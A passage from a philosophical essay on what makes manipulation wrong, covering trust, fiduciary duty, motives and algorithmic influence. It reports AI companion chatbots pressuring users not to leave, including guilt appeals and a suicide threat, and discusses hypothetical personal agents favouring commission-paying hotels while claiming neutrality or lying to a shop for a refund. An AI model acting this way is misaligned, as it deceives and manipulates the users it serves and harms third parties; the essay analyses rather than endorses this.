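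Sometimes people hand over that power themselves. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can withstand the sirens' song. Greenspan imagines a disloyal crew that uses the occasion to stage a mutiny. While the sirens are singing, the crew are right to ignore his orders to untie him, because he told them beforehand to do so. The mutineers use the same ropes for a purpose he never agreed to. A mutiny is closer to force than to manipulation. It would become manipulation if, hours after the island had disappeared, the crew told Ulysses that the sirens were still within earshot and he thanked them for keeping him tied up.

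People can exceed their authority even when they mean well. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. She may mean well, but the parents didn't give her the authority to redecorate. Similarly, Irving may owe Tonya an apology for the lie that kept her from going back to her abusive partner, even if he told it purely for her sake, because being her friend didn't entitle him to make that decision for her. If so, two people with the same attitude towards someone can differ in whether they wrong her, because she has given only one of them the authority to steer her. The betrayal-of-trust explanation is therefore only partly manipulator-centred.

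The betrayal account covers some open manipulation, which accounts based on concealment miss. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every onerous task as a favour, on the grounds that he could have assigned something worse. In one version, his employees also have to talk as if they had volunteered. They may know exactly what he is doing, but they can't say so, which makes it hard to dispute the terms.

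### Advisers, friends and partners

People go to lawyers, doctors and financial advisers about things they can't judge well for themselves, so they often can't tell whether the adviser is loyal. The law deals with this by treating some advisers as fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests first in the matter they are handling and must not profit from their position without the client's informed consent. Lawyers are the standard example, while whether doctors and financial advisers count as fiduciaries depends on the country and the service.

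A duty of loyalty doesn't oblige an adviser to do whatever the client wants. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a doctor who suggests a treatment other than opioids. He never committed to prescribing opioids, so he breaks no commitment, but he would break one if he stopped working for the patient's health. The duty also protects only the client. A lawyer may bluff the other side about how keen her client is to go to court, but she betrays her client if she exaggerates the risks of a trial to him so that he settles before her holiday.

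Friends and partners have looser terms, which they rarely spell out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is often benign and that courtship may even require it. A man who waits until the next day to answer a woman's message, so as not to seem too eager, is trying to influence what she thinks of him. She is probably doing the same, and neither would feel wronged to find out. But these looser terms would not excuse him if, once they were married, he faked chest pains whenever she planned to see her sister.

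We can see how much the relationship matters by keeping the tactic and the motive the same. Suppose Nadia, who has been low since her divorce, is thinking about a £900 walking holiday. Someone who privately thinks it sounds dreadful raves about it to her because he will get £50 if she books.

If he is a travel agent, she has little to complain about, since she knows that travel agents earn commission and she can discount his enthusiasm. If he is her doctor, she thought she was hearing a judgement about her health, and she would have good reason to find another doctor. If he is an old friend, he has betrayed her trust for £50. That may hurt her more than the doctor's behaviour would, although no professional body would discipline him for it.

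Suppose there is no £50, and he raves about the holiday only because he thinks a week outdoors would do her good. The friend seems to have done nothing wrong, and Nadia might be touched if she found out. The doctor's conduct is more doubtful, because she went to him for his honest opinion. So motives still matter, but the relationship determines which motives and methods she has accepted.

### Manipulation by strangers

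The alarm salesman who frightens a widow with talk of break-ins has no relationship with her. If manipulation is wrong because it betrays trust, it may seem that he can't wrong her.

One reply is that we trust strangers all the time. Baier mentions asking for directions in a foreign city, falling asleep on a train, and walking into lonely library stacks assuming that the other people there are looking for books. The widow likewise trusts the salesman not to invent burglaries. When he does, he lets her down rather than betrays her, in the terms of *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, but that may be enough to wrong her.

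Targets who don't trust the manipulator at all are harder to account for. The widow might think that all salesmen are liars and still be too frightened to send this one away. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* offers some help by distinguishing trust as an attitude from trusting behaviour. Soldiers who surrender to an enemy they expect to shoot them are still trusting that enemy when they come out with their hands up. The widow might also be trusting the salesman when she acts on what he tells her. But the distinction doesn't help with the recovering alcoholic whose rival openly tempts her to drink, because she isn't relying on him for anything.

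A defender could say that everyone has a standing commitment to treat others decently, whether or not those others expect it. Hawley does allow for commitments that people have by default, and the rival has certainly broken this one. But then trust no longer explains much. The rival acted wrongly by exploiting a woman's addiction to get her job, and we can say that without mentioning trust.

It seems more plausible that a breach of trust is one of several things that can make manipulation wrong. It explains why manipulation is worse coming from a friend or an adviser, and why Nadia could complain about her doctor's £50 even if she had a lovely holiday.

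### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, so the firms behind them are selling the relationship itself. Replika, for example, advertises "The AI companion who cares". Many of these firms earn more when users stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users say goodbye to chatbots. They first found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and were more likely to do so in longer conversations.

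They then held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. The user was GPT-4o, a language model that the researchers had instructed to chat like a person, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a stock goodbye, and two coders classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. Including it would lower the average to about 31%.

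To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the experiment and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Words from the reply | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average further messages in the experiment |
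|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 |
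| Ignoring the goodbye | | 3.2% | not tested |
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | | 0.23 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did. They stayed for an average of 98 seconds after the hint about one more thing, compared with 16 after the plain farewell. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed longer.

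The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, people answered politely, and some reassured the chatbot. Greenspan points out that manipulators often exploit traits their targets are glad to have, such as politeness and sympathy, and that seems to have happened here.

These people had met the chatbot only fifteen minutes earlier, so they can hardly have built up much trust in it. In a further experiment, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It apparently works through curiosity alone, which a stranger can also arouse. The needier appeals might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but these experiments didn't test that.

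A last experiment bears on Greenspan's point that people can withdraw their trust. Its 1,137 participants saw a short exchange from a fictional app. The needy and the restraining replies made people more inclined to stop using the app and to hold the company liable. The hint, which was the tactic that kept people longest, had no significant effect on either, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. So a firm that worried only about losing its users' trust would have little reason to give up the hint.

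Two studies from 2026 look at more than how AI companions respond when users say goodbye. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Most of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions' messages included attempts to coax users into talking longer, claims that the companion needed their care, and unwanted sexual content. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion's reply included a suicide threat. The researchers recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted publicly about their companions, so the study can't show how common such messages are.

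Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, worked through five companion apps with a script, from signing up to cancelling a subscription. They found substantial "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the firm at the user's expense, in all five. When a user closes a chat on HiWaifu, for example, the app suggests similar characters to chat with, which conflicts with the character's role as a devoted partner. Their definition of a dark pattern applies whatever the designer intended, so finding one doesn't prove bad faith.

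"You're leaving already?" is a nice thing for a friend to say at the door. The friend is telling the guest that she is good company, and is relying on her to go home anyway if she needs to. On a companion app, the same words serve a firm that earns money from the user's time, and the user has no reason to think that anyone will miss her.

### Personal agents and conflicts of interest

A personal agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, for example by buying things and sending messages. Someone who gives an agent access to her credit card and inbox is in a similar position to Ulysses, since the agent saves her trouble only if she doesn't supervise it closely.

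Suppose she asks her agent to book a hotel in Lisbon, and the agent's provider earns a commission from one chain. The agent books a decent room in that chain and tells her it was the best match. She may like the hotel and never suspect anything. Still, like Nadia with her doctor, she thought the agent was choosing for her benefit alone.

A human agent who owed her a fiduciary duty would have to tell her about the commission and get her consent. The same rule would make sense for software. Before the agent books anything, the provider could show her which sellers pay it and let her tell the agent to ignore those payments. A paragraph in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, because people use an agent to avoid reading that sort of thing.

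Loyalty to the user doesn't determine how an agent should treat everyone else. If an agent gets a user a refund by telling a shop that her grandmother is dying, it has served her well but manipulated the shop assistant. An agent needs limits on what it may do for its client, as does a lawyer who bluffs the other side.

The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed that companies holding a lot of personal data should count as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that such a company's directors also have duties to its shareholders, who profit when it exploits its users. The objection is strong when advertisers fund the company and weaker when users pay for an agent, although a provider that charges a subscription can also take commissions.

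### Whether an AI system can betray anyone

On Baier's account, a companion chatbot without good will can't betray its user. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a chatbot's message about "the love that we shared". If there was no love, a user who relied on it was mistaken about the chatbot, but the chatbot did not betray him.

The provider is a better candidate because it chose to advertise a companion who cares, and it controls what that companion will be like in the future. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who grieve, much as they would for a person, when an update or a shutdown ends the relationship. By selling devotion, a firm also invites a kind of loyalty that sellers of ordinary products do not.

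Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a firm in the full sense. Hawley was sceptical because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance doesn't carry over to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, answers her by appealing to commitments, which are the basis of Hawley's own account of trust. That reply seems good for firms, since they plainly make commitments in their contracts and advertisements, whether or not they can have good will.

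The AI system itself can arguably betray someone. In a remark quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Jones holds that we can trust only things with wills, but allows that these include agents "natural or artificial". Hawley's account supports the claim more strongly, because it doesn't require any particular motive. If an AI agent tells its user that it will consider only her interests and then favours a hotel chain, it seems to have broken a commitment. We would say that a human secretary who did this had betrayed her, even if his employer had told him to, because he could have refused or warned her.

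It is hard to show that the commitment was the agent's own. If a provider sets up its agent to favour the chain, we can fully explain the betrayal by saying that the provider made a promise through the agent and broke it. But suppose the provider told the agent to ignore commissions and tested it carefully, and the agent favoured the chain anyway. The provider hasn't been disloyal, so either the agent betrayed the user or nobody did. Baier's account implies that nobody did, at least if the agent has no good will to withhold. Hawley's account allows us to say that the agent did, provided that a system can commit itself through what it tells people.

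## Can a manipulator's attitude make the act wrong?

Hawley's account of trust can explain a betrayal without mentioning anyone's motives, but most explanations that focus on the manipulator trace the wrong to a vice, bad faith or indifference. They therefore work only if an attitude can make an act wrong, which many philosophers doubt. On their view, someone who does a permissible thing for a nasty reason shows himself to be a worse person, but his act is still permissible.

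### Two advisers

To test this, we need a case in which only the attitude varies. Helen asks a financial adviser, Anna, about her savings. Anna says that Helen's fund charges 1.5% a year and that a very similar one charges 0.3%. She adds that either fund could lose a fifth of its value in a bad year, and that she will earn £200 if Helen switches. All of this is true, and it is everything Helen needs to know. Anna says it because she wants Helen to understand her choice.

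Suppose Helen sees Brian instead, and he says the same words in the same tone. Brian wants the £200. He doesn't care whether Helen understands anything, and he would have talked about football if that had sold more funds. Helen switches and is better off, just as she would have been with Anna.

On Klenk's definition, Brian manipulates Helen and Anna doesn't. But it is not obvious that Brian does anything wrong by telling Helen exactly what Anna would have told her.

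### The argument against motives

The doctrine of double effect says that it can be permissible to cause a harm that one merely foresees when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. In 1991 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked the doctrine by imagining a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to answer that this depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children, as if he had to examine his own intentions to find out whether he may drop the bombs. Her *Physician-Assisted Suicide* attacks the same doctrine in a medical setting.

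In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) calls the appeal of double effect illusory and tries to explain the source of the illusion. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, he thinks we can use a moral principle either to decide what to do or to assess how someone else decided. If a man breaks a promise for selfish reasons, his selfishness is a fault in how he decided, but normally the act is wrong because he promised.

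Applied to manipulation, the argument goes like this:

1. Whether an act is permissible depends on considerations that the agent can weigh in deciding whether to do it.
2. The agent's own motive isn't one of those considerations.
3. So the agent's motive doesn't settle whether the act is permissible.

Brian's case makes this hard to reject. Suppose he asks a colleague beforehand whether he may tell Helen about the cheaper fund. A sensible colleague would ask about the charges and when Helen plans to retire. If the colleague instead said "only if you care about her", and Brian couldn't make himself care by two o'clock, he would have to leave Helen paying five times as much as she needs to, which hardly anyone would want.

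Scanlon also has an answer to cases in which intention does seem to matter. *Intention and Permissibility*, his exchange with Dancy, includes two cases about a doctor. In the first, a drug is scarce, and a doctor who can save either one patient or five others may give it to the five. In the second, the five need organs, and the doctor would withhold the drug from the one patient so that he dies in time to provide them. This seems absolutely wrong, and a natural explanation is that the doctor intends the death. Scanlon instead explains the difference by what can justify withholding aid. Getting someone's organs can't justify it, whatever the doctor intends.

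We can treat the alarm salesman in the same way. He has no good reason to frighten a widow more than the facts warrant, whether he wants her to be frightened or just knows that she will be.

Scanlon's argument about the hospital leaves open whether intention matters to permissibility in other cases. Manipulation could be a case where it does, so both premises are worth testing on the advisers.

### Testing the premises

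The claim that permissibility depends on what an agent can weigh fits the advisers' case well. Brian and Anna can both consider the charges, the risk and Helen's age, all of which favour telling her about the cheaper fund.

The claim still allows for duties to decide in a certain way. Suppose a hiring panel appoints the best candidate, but only because she is the chairman's niece. The other candidates can complain even though none of them should have got the job, because the panel owed them a decision on merit. The panel could have weighed that duty in advance. Helen may have a similar complaint against Brian. If he recommended the fund without checking whether it suited her, he failed to make a check that an adviser owes a client, and was lucky that it turned out well. If he checked thoroughly because complaints cost him commission, it is hard to say what else he owed her.

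The claim that people can't weigh their own motives is more doubtful. One argument for it is that we can't choose our motives, and another is that it is odd to look inward when deciding what to do. In a doctoral thesis on whether intentions matter to permissibility, Markoc finds both flawed. Brian can't make himself care about Helen, but he can notice that he doesn't and ask Anna to take the meeting. And looking inward isn't always odd. A woman about to tell her friend an unpleasant rumour might well stop to ask herself whether she is trying to help or just enjoying it.

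Scanlon can explain most such cases by what he calls the predictive significance of motives. Someone who enjoys passing on a rumour will probably do it cruelly, and Brian will probably be less than truthful when a client would do best in a fund that pays Brian nothing. So Brian's manager has a reason to monitor him but no reason to interrupt his meeting with Helen. This explanation seems to me to fit cases like the rumour as well as Brian's, since the woman really needs to know whether her friend would be better off hearing the rumour, and from whom.

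Markoc concludes that the best evidence against the relevance of intentions is that nobody has given a good argument that they matter. Virtue ethicists are the obvious people to look to for such an argument.

### Three virtue-ethical replies

Michael Slote gives the most direct reply. In his agent-based theory, set out in *Morals from Motives* (2001), the moral status of an act depends entirely on the motives it expresses. Greed and indifference are bad motives, so Brian acts wrongly and Anna doesn't.

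It is unclear what Brian should do instead. Slote discusses a similar example from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which a prosecutor brings a case he ought to bring, but does so out of malice. Slote answers, roughly, that people can refrain from acting on bad motives, and that a prosecutor who dropped the case because he didn't care about the public good would also act wrongly. But if Brian says nothing, Helen goes on paying 1.5%. If both speaking and staying silent would be wrong because of what Brian is like, the theory gives him no way to choose between them, although speaking is plainly better for Helen.

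In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an act is right if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. This gives Brian clear advice, which is to say what a good adviser would say. He has already done that, so his act is right. Hursthouse can add that he didn't act well, since he lacked a good adviser's reasons, but this is close to what Scanlon says about him. A follower of Hursthouse could insist that a good adviser's act is saying those words in order to help Helen. Then Brian's act isn't right, but the theory has the same trouble as Slote's.

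Christine Swanton defends a target-centred theory in *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View* (2003), where a "target" is what a virtue aims at, not a person being manipulated. An act is generous if it achieves what generosity aims at, so a man who pays for a stranger's train ticket to impress his date can still act generously. But Swanton allows that some virtues also aim at having the right feelings or motives, so nobody can hit their targets while feeling nothing.

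This seems the most promising of the three, because it lets attitudes matter in some relationships and not in others. Good financial advice mostly aims to help the client understand her options, and Brian's does that, but being a good friend takes more. If Helen's oldest friend gave her the same advice for the same £200 and cared no more than Brian does, he would have failed as a friend even though the advice was good. Still, Swanton's theory doesn't specify which virtues require a particular attitude. Someone who thinks that respect for a person's reasoning requires one has to argue for this separately, and the example of the advisers makes that claim look doubtful.

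### What an act means

Scanlon himself gives attitudes an important role. He distinguishes whether an act is permissible from its meaning, which is the significance it has for people given the agent's reasons for doing it. If Helen found out what Brian was thinking, she might reasonably decide not to invite him to her retirement party, and if she found out what her friend was thinking, she might reconsider the whole friendship. For Scanlon, blame consists of this sort of change in a relationship, and it can be appropriate even when the act was permissible.

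This may explain most of what people feel about Brian, and about the politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself. People have reason to trust Brian and the politician less, but it doesn't follow that either has wronged them.

Scanlon also accepts that someone's reasons for acting can sometimes affect whether the act is permissible, as when he has led others to expect that he is acting for certain reasons. Suppose Brian hides the commission and tells Helen he is only thinking of her. Now his motive matters, because he has said something false about it. He can also take this into account in deciding what to say, and he doesn't have to change his motive, since he could tell her about the £200.

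If we use Klenk's account to explain why manipulation is wrong, the argument against motives is a weaker objection to accounts based on concealment or bad faith than to his. The manipulative Ruth asks her brother to drive their mother so that their mother can ambush him about the house. She could stop wronging him by admitting her plan, whereas Brian's indifference would remain even if he admitted it.

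### When the target sees through it

The strongest argument for looking at the manipulator is that a failed attempt at manipulation can still be manipulative and wrong. Klenk points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, the Trojan horse would have been only an attempt at manipulation had the scheme failed.

Suppose a father hints that his daughter's grandmother may not have many Christmases left, but the daughter spoke to her grandmother that morning and heard about her plans for a skiing holiday. She sees at once what her father is doing, feels no guilt, and stays where she is. His remark has not affected her beliefs, reasoning or choices. Yet it was manipulative, and she could fairly tell him not to do that again.

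An explanation based on harm, lost autonomy or an induced mistake hardly applies here, because the daughter suffered none of them. If her father's remark was manipulative anyway, something about him seems to have made it so. This supports Klenk's distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated, since the father acted manipulatively but his daughter was not manipulated.

It is less clear that his attitude also made the remark wrong. A pickpocket who puts his hand into an empty pocket does something wrong, and only his aim distinguishes this from an accident on a crowded bus. But we understand why the attempt is wrong by thinking about successful theft, which is wrong largely because of what it does to its victims. Similarly, trying to frighten a daughter into coming home could be wrong because succeeding would be wrong.

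Scanlon can agree that the failed attempt was wrong without giving any weight to the father's motives, because he can appeal to what the father believed. Suppose the father had misheard a message from the hospital and sincerely believed that the grandmother was dying. He might say the same words, just as keen to have his daughter home, but he wouldn't be manipulating her. He differs from the dishonest father in what he believes, not in what he wants. The dishonest father knew that his remark would mislead his daughter if it worked, and he could weigh that before speaking.

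Failed manipulation therefore shows that we can't ignore the manipulator's state of mind. But his beliefs and aims may be what matter, rather than how much he cares. Brian, who isn't trying to mislead anyone, remains a weak example of wrongdoing.

### Gibert's appeal to other rights

Sophie Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) explains the wrong without appealing to the manipulator's attitudes. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when and because it infringes some other right of the target, so manipulation as such is not a further wrong.

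Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes Gibert's cases. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties seem cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks a charming family man as an expert witness. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe until he tries something reckless. A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. In each case someone makes another person's reasoning worse, and Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong, not even a wrong that other considerations outweigh. For instance, nobody owes the hostage taker an apology afterwards.

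Parmer isn't convinced. Locking people up normally needs a justification, even though nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for arresting him either. Parmer also thinks people disagree about whether these tactics are acceptable in courtrooms and sales. Where they are acceptable, the conventions of a competitive activity may explain why. That explanation fits the basketball player better than the saleswoman, because the player's opponent knows he is in a contest and the saleswoman's customer may not.

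Gibert's view handles the two advisers easily, since Brian infringes none of Helen's rights. The case of Molly and Sue, two friends who both like Tom, is harder for it to explain. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this is ad hoc without a general theory of our rights against interference, which Gibert doesn't offer. Gibert also has the odd task of explaining why we have a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated.

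The second part of this objection seems too strong, because misleading someone is narrower than manipulating him, and there are familiar reasons to object to misleading people. But the worry about inventing rights is serious when the pressure misleads nobody. When the rival tempts his colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink, she may have a right that he not exploit her addiction, but that sounds rather like a right against a certain kind of manipulation.

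An abstract in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) takes this step openly. Like Gibert, it holds that worsening someone's reasoning isn't always wrong, particularly where people have adequate defences. But it argues that some sales tactics are wrong even though they aren't deceptive, coercive or harmful, and it proposes a separate right to mental integrity to explain why. This right protects against intrusions into people's minds that neither consent nor a legitimate social convention authorises. The proposal covers cases that Gibert's view may miss. However, the more closely the new right matches our judgements about manipulation, the less it reduces the wrong of manipulation to anything else.

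Parmer also asks why, if Gibert is right, people so often complain about manipulation itself. One answer is that "you manipulated me", like "you treated me badly", is a convenient way to refer to several different wrongs. This may be enough for ordinary conversation, but it doesn't explain why people group these particular wrongs together.

### Renzo's alternative

Massimo Renzo has criticised Gibert's view, and his own account proposes a wrong that is special to manipulation, which she says we can do without. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo thinks a manipulator takes over the target's ability to act on reasons and turns it against itself. A thief who steals a man's car uses his property, but a con man who persuades him to hand over the keys uses the man's own deliberation to carry out the theft. Renzo considers this a special way of using someone as a mere means.

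A manipulator's attitude can make the act wrong even when he has no selfish purpose. If Irving tricks Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, he has made her happiness his end, but he is imposing that end on her instead of leaving her free to decide how to pursue it. This explains better than a list of rights does why Irving might owe Tonya an apology.

Renzo's account doesn't support the claim that Brian wrongs Helen, because she responds well to good reasons. It is also only partly target-centred, because it requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with the target's reasoning. The account is weakest in the case of Gibert's saleswoman, who uses the customer's own comparison of prices to get him to spend more. Renzo seems to have to say that she uses him as a mere means, which is a serious charge for showing him the suits first. Renzo also needs to add something about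 attempts, because the daughter sees through her father's remark and so nobody takes over her reasoning.

### Noggle's appeal to mistakes

Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is presumptively immoral because it gets someone to make a mistake, such as forming a false belief or giving in against her better judgement, and making mistakes is bad. The worst manipulation also damages people's wellbeing or autonomy. In extreme situations, manipulation can be justified.

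This explanation covers both trickery and pressure, and it doesn't depend on whether the manipulator is greedy, kind or indifferent. It also explains why people object to manipulation that does them no other harm, since most of us would rather not be mistaken, even when the mistake has no bad consequences.

Cohen doubts that the badness of mistakes is the right sort of badness. He and Noggle discuss each other's views in *Manipulation: A Debate*, edited by De Marco and Davies for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. A related worry is that people often experience manipulation as a violation. A woman who misreads a timetable and misses her train has made a mistake, but this is not a violation. If her sister changes the clocks to make her miss it, the woman has made much the same mistake but has far more reason to be angry.

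Noggle could reply that deliberately causing something bad is worse than letting it happen. Stubbing a toe hurts as much as having someone stamp on it, but nobody concludes that the wrongness of stamping has nothing to do with pain. This reply seems good but incomplete. It relies on the sister having caused the mistake on purpose, and the badness of mistakes doesn't explain why that should matter so much.

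The same difficulty comes up with honest errors. A weather forecaster who wrongly predicts sunshine may lead thousands of people to leave their umbrellas at home, but she hasn't manipulated them. Noggle's 1996 account excluded her because she wasn't trying to lead anyone away from what she thought was true. If we keep that condition, whether someone is a manipulator still depends on what she is trying to do. Without it, we need another way to distinguish the forecaster from a manipulator. We can't use the mistaken belief about the weather, because it would be no better or worse if a manipulator had caused it.

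## Manipulation without a culpable manipulator

If manipulation requires trying to lead someone astray, then the honest weather forecaster doesn't manipulate anyone, and neither does a machine that can't try to do anything, whatever its effect on people.

The philosopher Allen Wood, by contrast, allows for manipulation without a manipulator in *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation* (2014), giving advertising and the market as examples. Although somebody writes each advertisement to sell something, advertisements can together have effects that nobody intends. A shoe company wants people to buy its trainers, and a travel company wants them to book its cruises. Neither is trying to make people feel that they always lack something, but thousands of such advertisements may have that effect.

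The market is a clearer example. Suppose crisp manufacturers try out dozens of packets a year, keep the ones that sell, and copy each other's successes. After twenty years, the shelves are full of packets that get people to eat twice as much as they meant to. Each designer may only have copied what sold, without knowing why it sold.

Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a word like "manipulation" should refer to "objective facts" that give us reasons to condemn something. If manipulation is that kind of fact, we can study what the packets do to shoppers before we know whether anybody is to blame. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar make a related argument about companies that use AI and people's data to shape their behaviour. They think the charge of manipulation has more force against the whole structure than against single interactions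 within it.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Wood's idea conflicts with any account that makes manipulation depend on the manipulator's mind. We can set out the conflict as three claims:

1. Whatever manipulates people must have a certain state of mind, such as Baron's combination of an aim and too little concern for the target.
2. Some machines and institutions have no such state of mind.
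3. Those machines and institutions manipulate people.

Anyone who accepts two of these has to reject the other, yet there is something to be said for each.

If manipulation didn't require a certain state of mind in the manipulator, far too much would count as manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who feels bad about staying in after looking at photos of her friends' parties on a social network. Just then her friend Brandon invites her to a concert, and she says yes, though she isn't in a good state to decide. Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he had no idea how she felt.

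Graff also explains why it is hard to find a manipulative intention behind a social network. Most philosophers who write about group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals, but each employee may be able to say truthfully that they never intended the result. A company's official statements are too carefully controlled to reveal much, and it is highly controversial whether algorithms have intentions at all. These difficulties show that a manipulative intention is hard to identify, but they don't show that none exists. The case that there is none is strongest for a system that only ranks posts, and weaker for language models, some of which behave in experiments as if they had plans.

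*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are horrified but can't look away, and both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer did not expect this. At least the horrified viewers seem to have been manipulated, though not by the engineer.

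### Changing the concept

A conservative response to the puzzle is to keep the usual concept of manipulation and look for people behind the machine. That works when a firm sets out to exploit its users, but not in the engineer's case. A dismissive response is to treat talk of manipulative machines as loose speech, like saying that a car doesn't want to start. An ameliorative response is to change the concept to serve our purposes better.

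In the chapter *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) develop a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the chapter for the view that machines manipulate only in a looser sense than people do. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, which summarises the chapter, makes the stronger claim that algorithms "really can manipulate people".

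*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* rejects the simplest account of manipulation that doesn't require intention, which counts any influence that bypasses or subverts someone's rational decision-making. Its counterexample is Daniel, who is three months sober and has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger's face has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

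Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a feature or behaviour manipulates people only if its tendency to influence them in this way partly explains why it is there. The stranger's face would look the same if it had no effect on Daniel, and Brandon would have sent his message however Alice felt, so neither meets the condition. The gun advertisements do meet it, since they appear where they do because people respond to them. The crisp packets also meet it, since they are on the shelves because of their effect on shoppers.

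A simpler case helps show what the condition adds. A lorry splashes a road sign, leaving a streak of mud that looks like an arrow pointing left. A driver follows it and gets lost. The mud misled her, but it isn't there because it misleads people, so she wasn't manipulated. Now suppose the owner of a farm shop down the road to the left is responsible for cleaning the sign, but leaves the mud because lost drivers buy from the shop. The arrow's effect on drivers now partly explains why it is still there, and drivers now seem to be manipulated. But this doesn't settle the matter in favour of Pepp and colleagues, because the owner also has an aim. That would take a case like the recommender system, where the effect on people helps explain the influence without anyone aiming at that effect.

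Graff thinks the condition is a step in the right direction but objects that it is often impossible to explain the outputs of a complex learning algorithm. This seems too pessimistic. The engineers may not know which details of a video matter, but they know that training favours whatever keeps people watching. It is harder to find out why people watch. The same system will show gardening videos to a keen gardener and propaganda to someone who is appalled by it, in both cases because they keep watching. To say that only the propaganda manipulates, we have to know that it keeps people watching by bypassing their judgement. We can't establish that from records of watching time, though interviews with viewers might help.

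The condition also covers some odd cases, such as newborn babies, who probably cry as they do partly because crying brings adults running before the adults have thought about it. Hardly anyone would say that a newborn manipulates its parents, except in the neutral sense some scientists use. Pepp and colleagues can reply that their condition is only necessary, so they needn't count the baby as a manipulator. But then they need a further condition that excludes the baby and includes the recommender system, and the obvious candidates, such as an aim or a lack of concern, are states of mind.

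### Indifference as a function

Klenk defines manipulation by indifference to whether the target sees reasons. Although this indifference sounds like another state of mind, he thinks we can also understand it in terms of function. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he gives the example of a video site's "watch next video" option. If its function is to keep people watching, and revealing reasons to them is no part of that function, then it manipulates them, whatever anybody intended. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he accepts that it is a metaphor to say YouTube's recommender system "wants" people to stay, but he thinks the metaphor is apt because the system optimises for keeping them there.

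This reading and the condition that Pepp and colleagues propose can classify a system differently when it gives people good reasons. Suppose a newspaper's algorithm puts careful, well-argued articles at the top because readers spend longer on them. The algorithm doesn't bypass anyone's judgement, so Pepp and colleagues don't have to call this manipulation. Klenk does, because the algorithm would have put horoscopes at the top if those had held readers longer. The case resembles that of the politician who gives voters good arguments only because they win votes, but it is even harder to see what the newspaper's readers have to complain about.

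Klenk discusses a real case of this sort in an earlier paper, *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*. He reports that the nutrition app Cronometer emails its users to say that most people who log at least one activity in their first week keep using the app. The email may give users a reason to log something, but Klenk thinks the app isn't really aiming to reveal reasons if giving them merely happens to be the most reliable way to get people to act.

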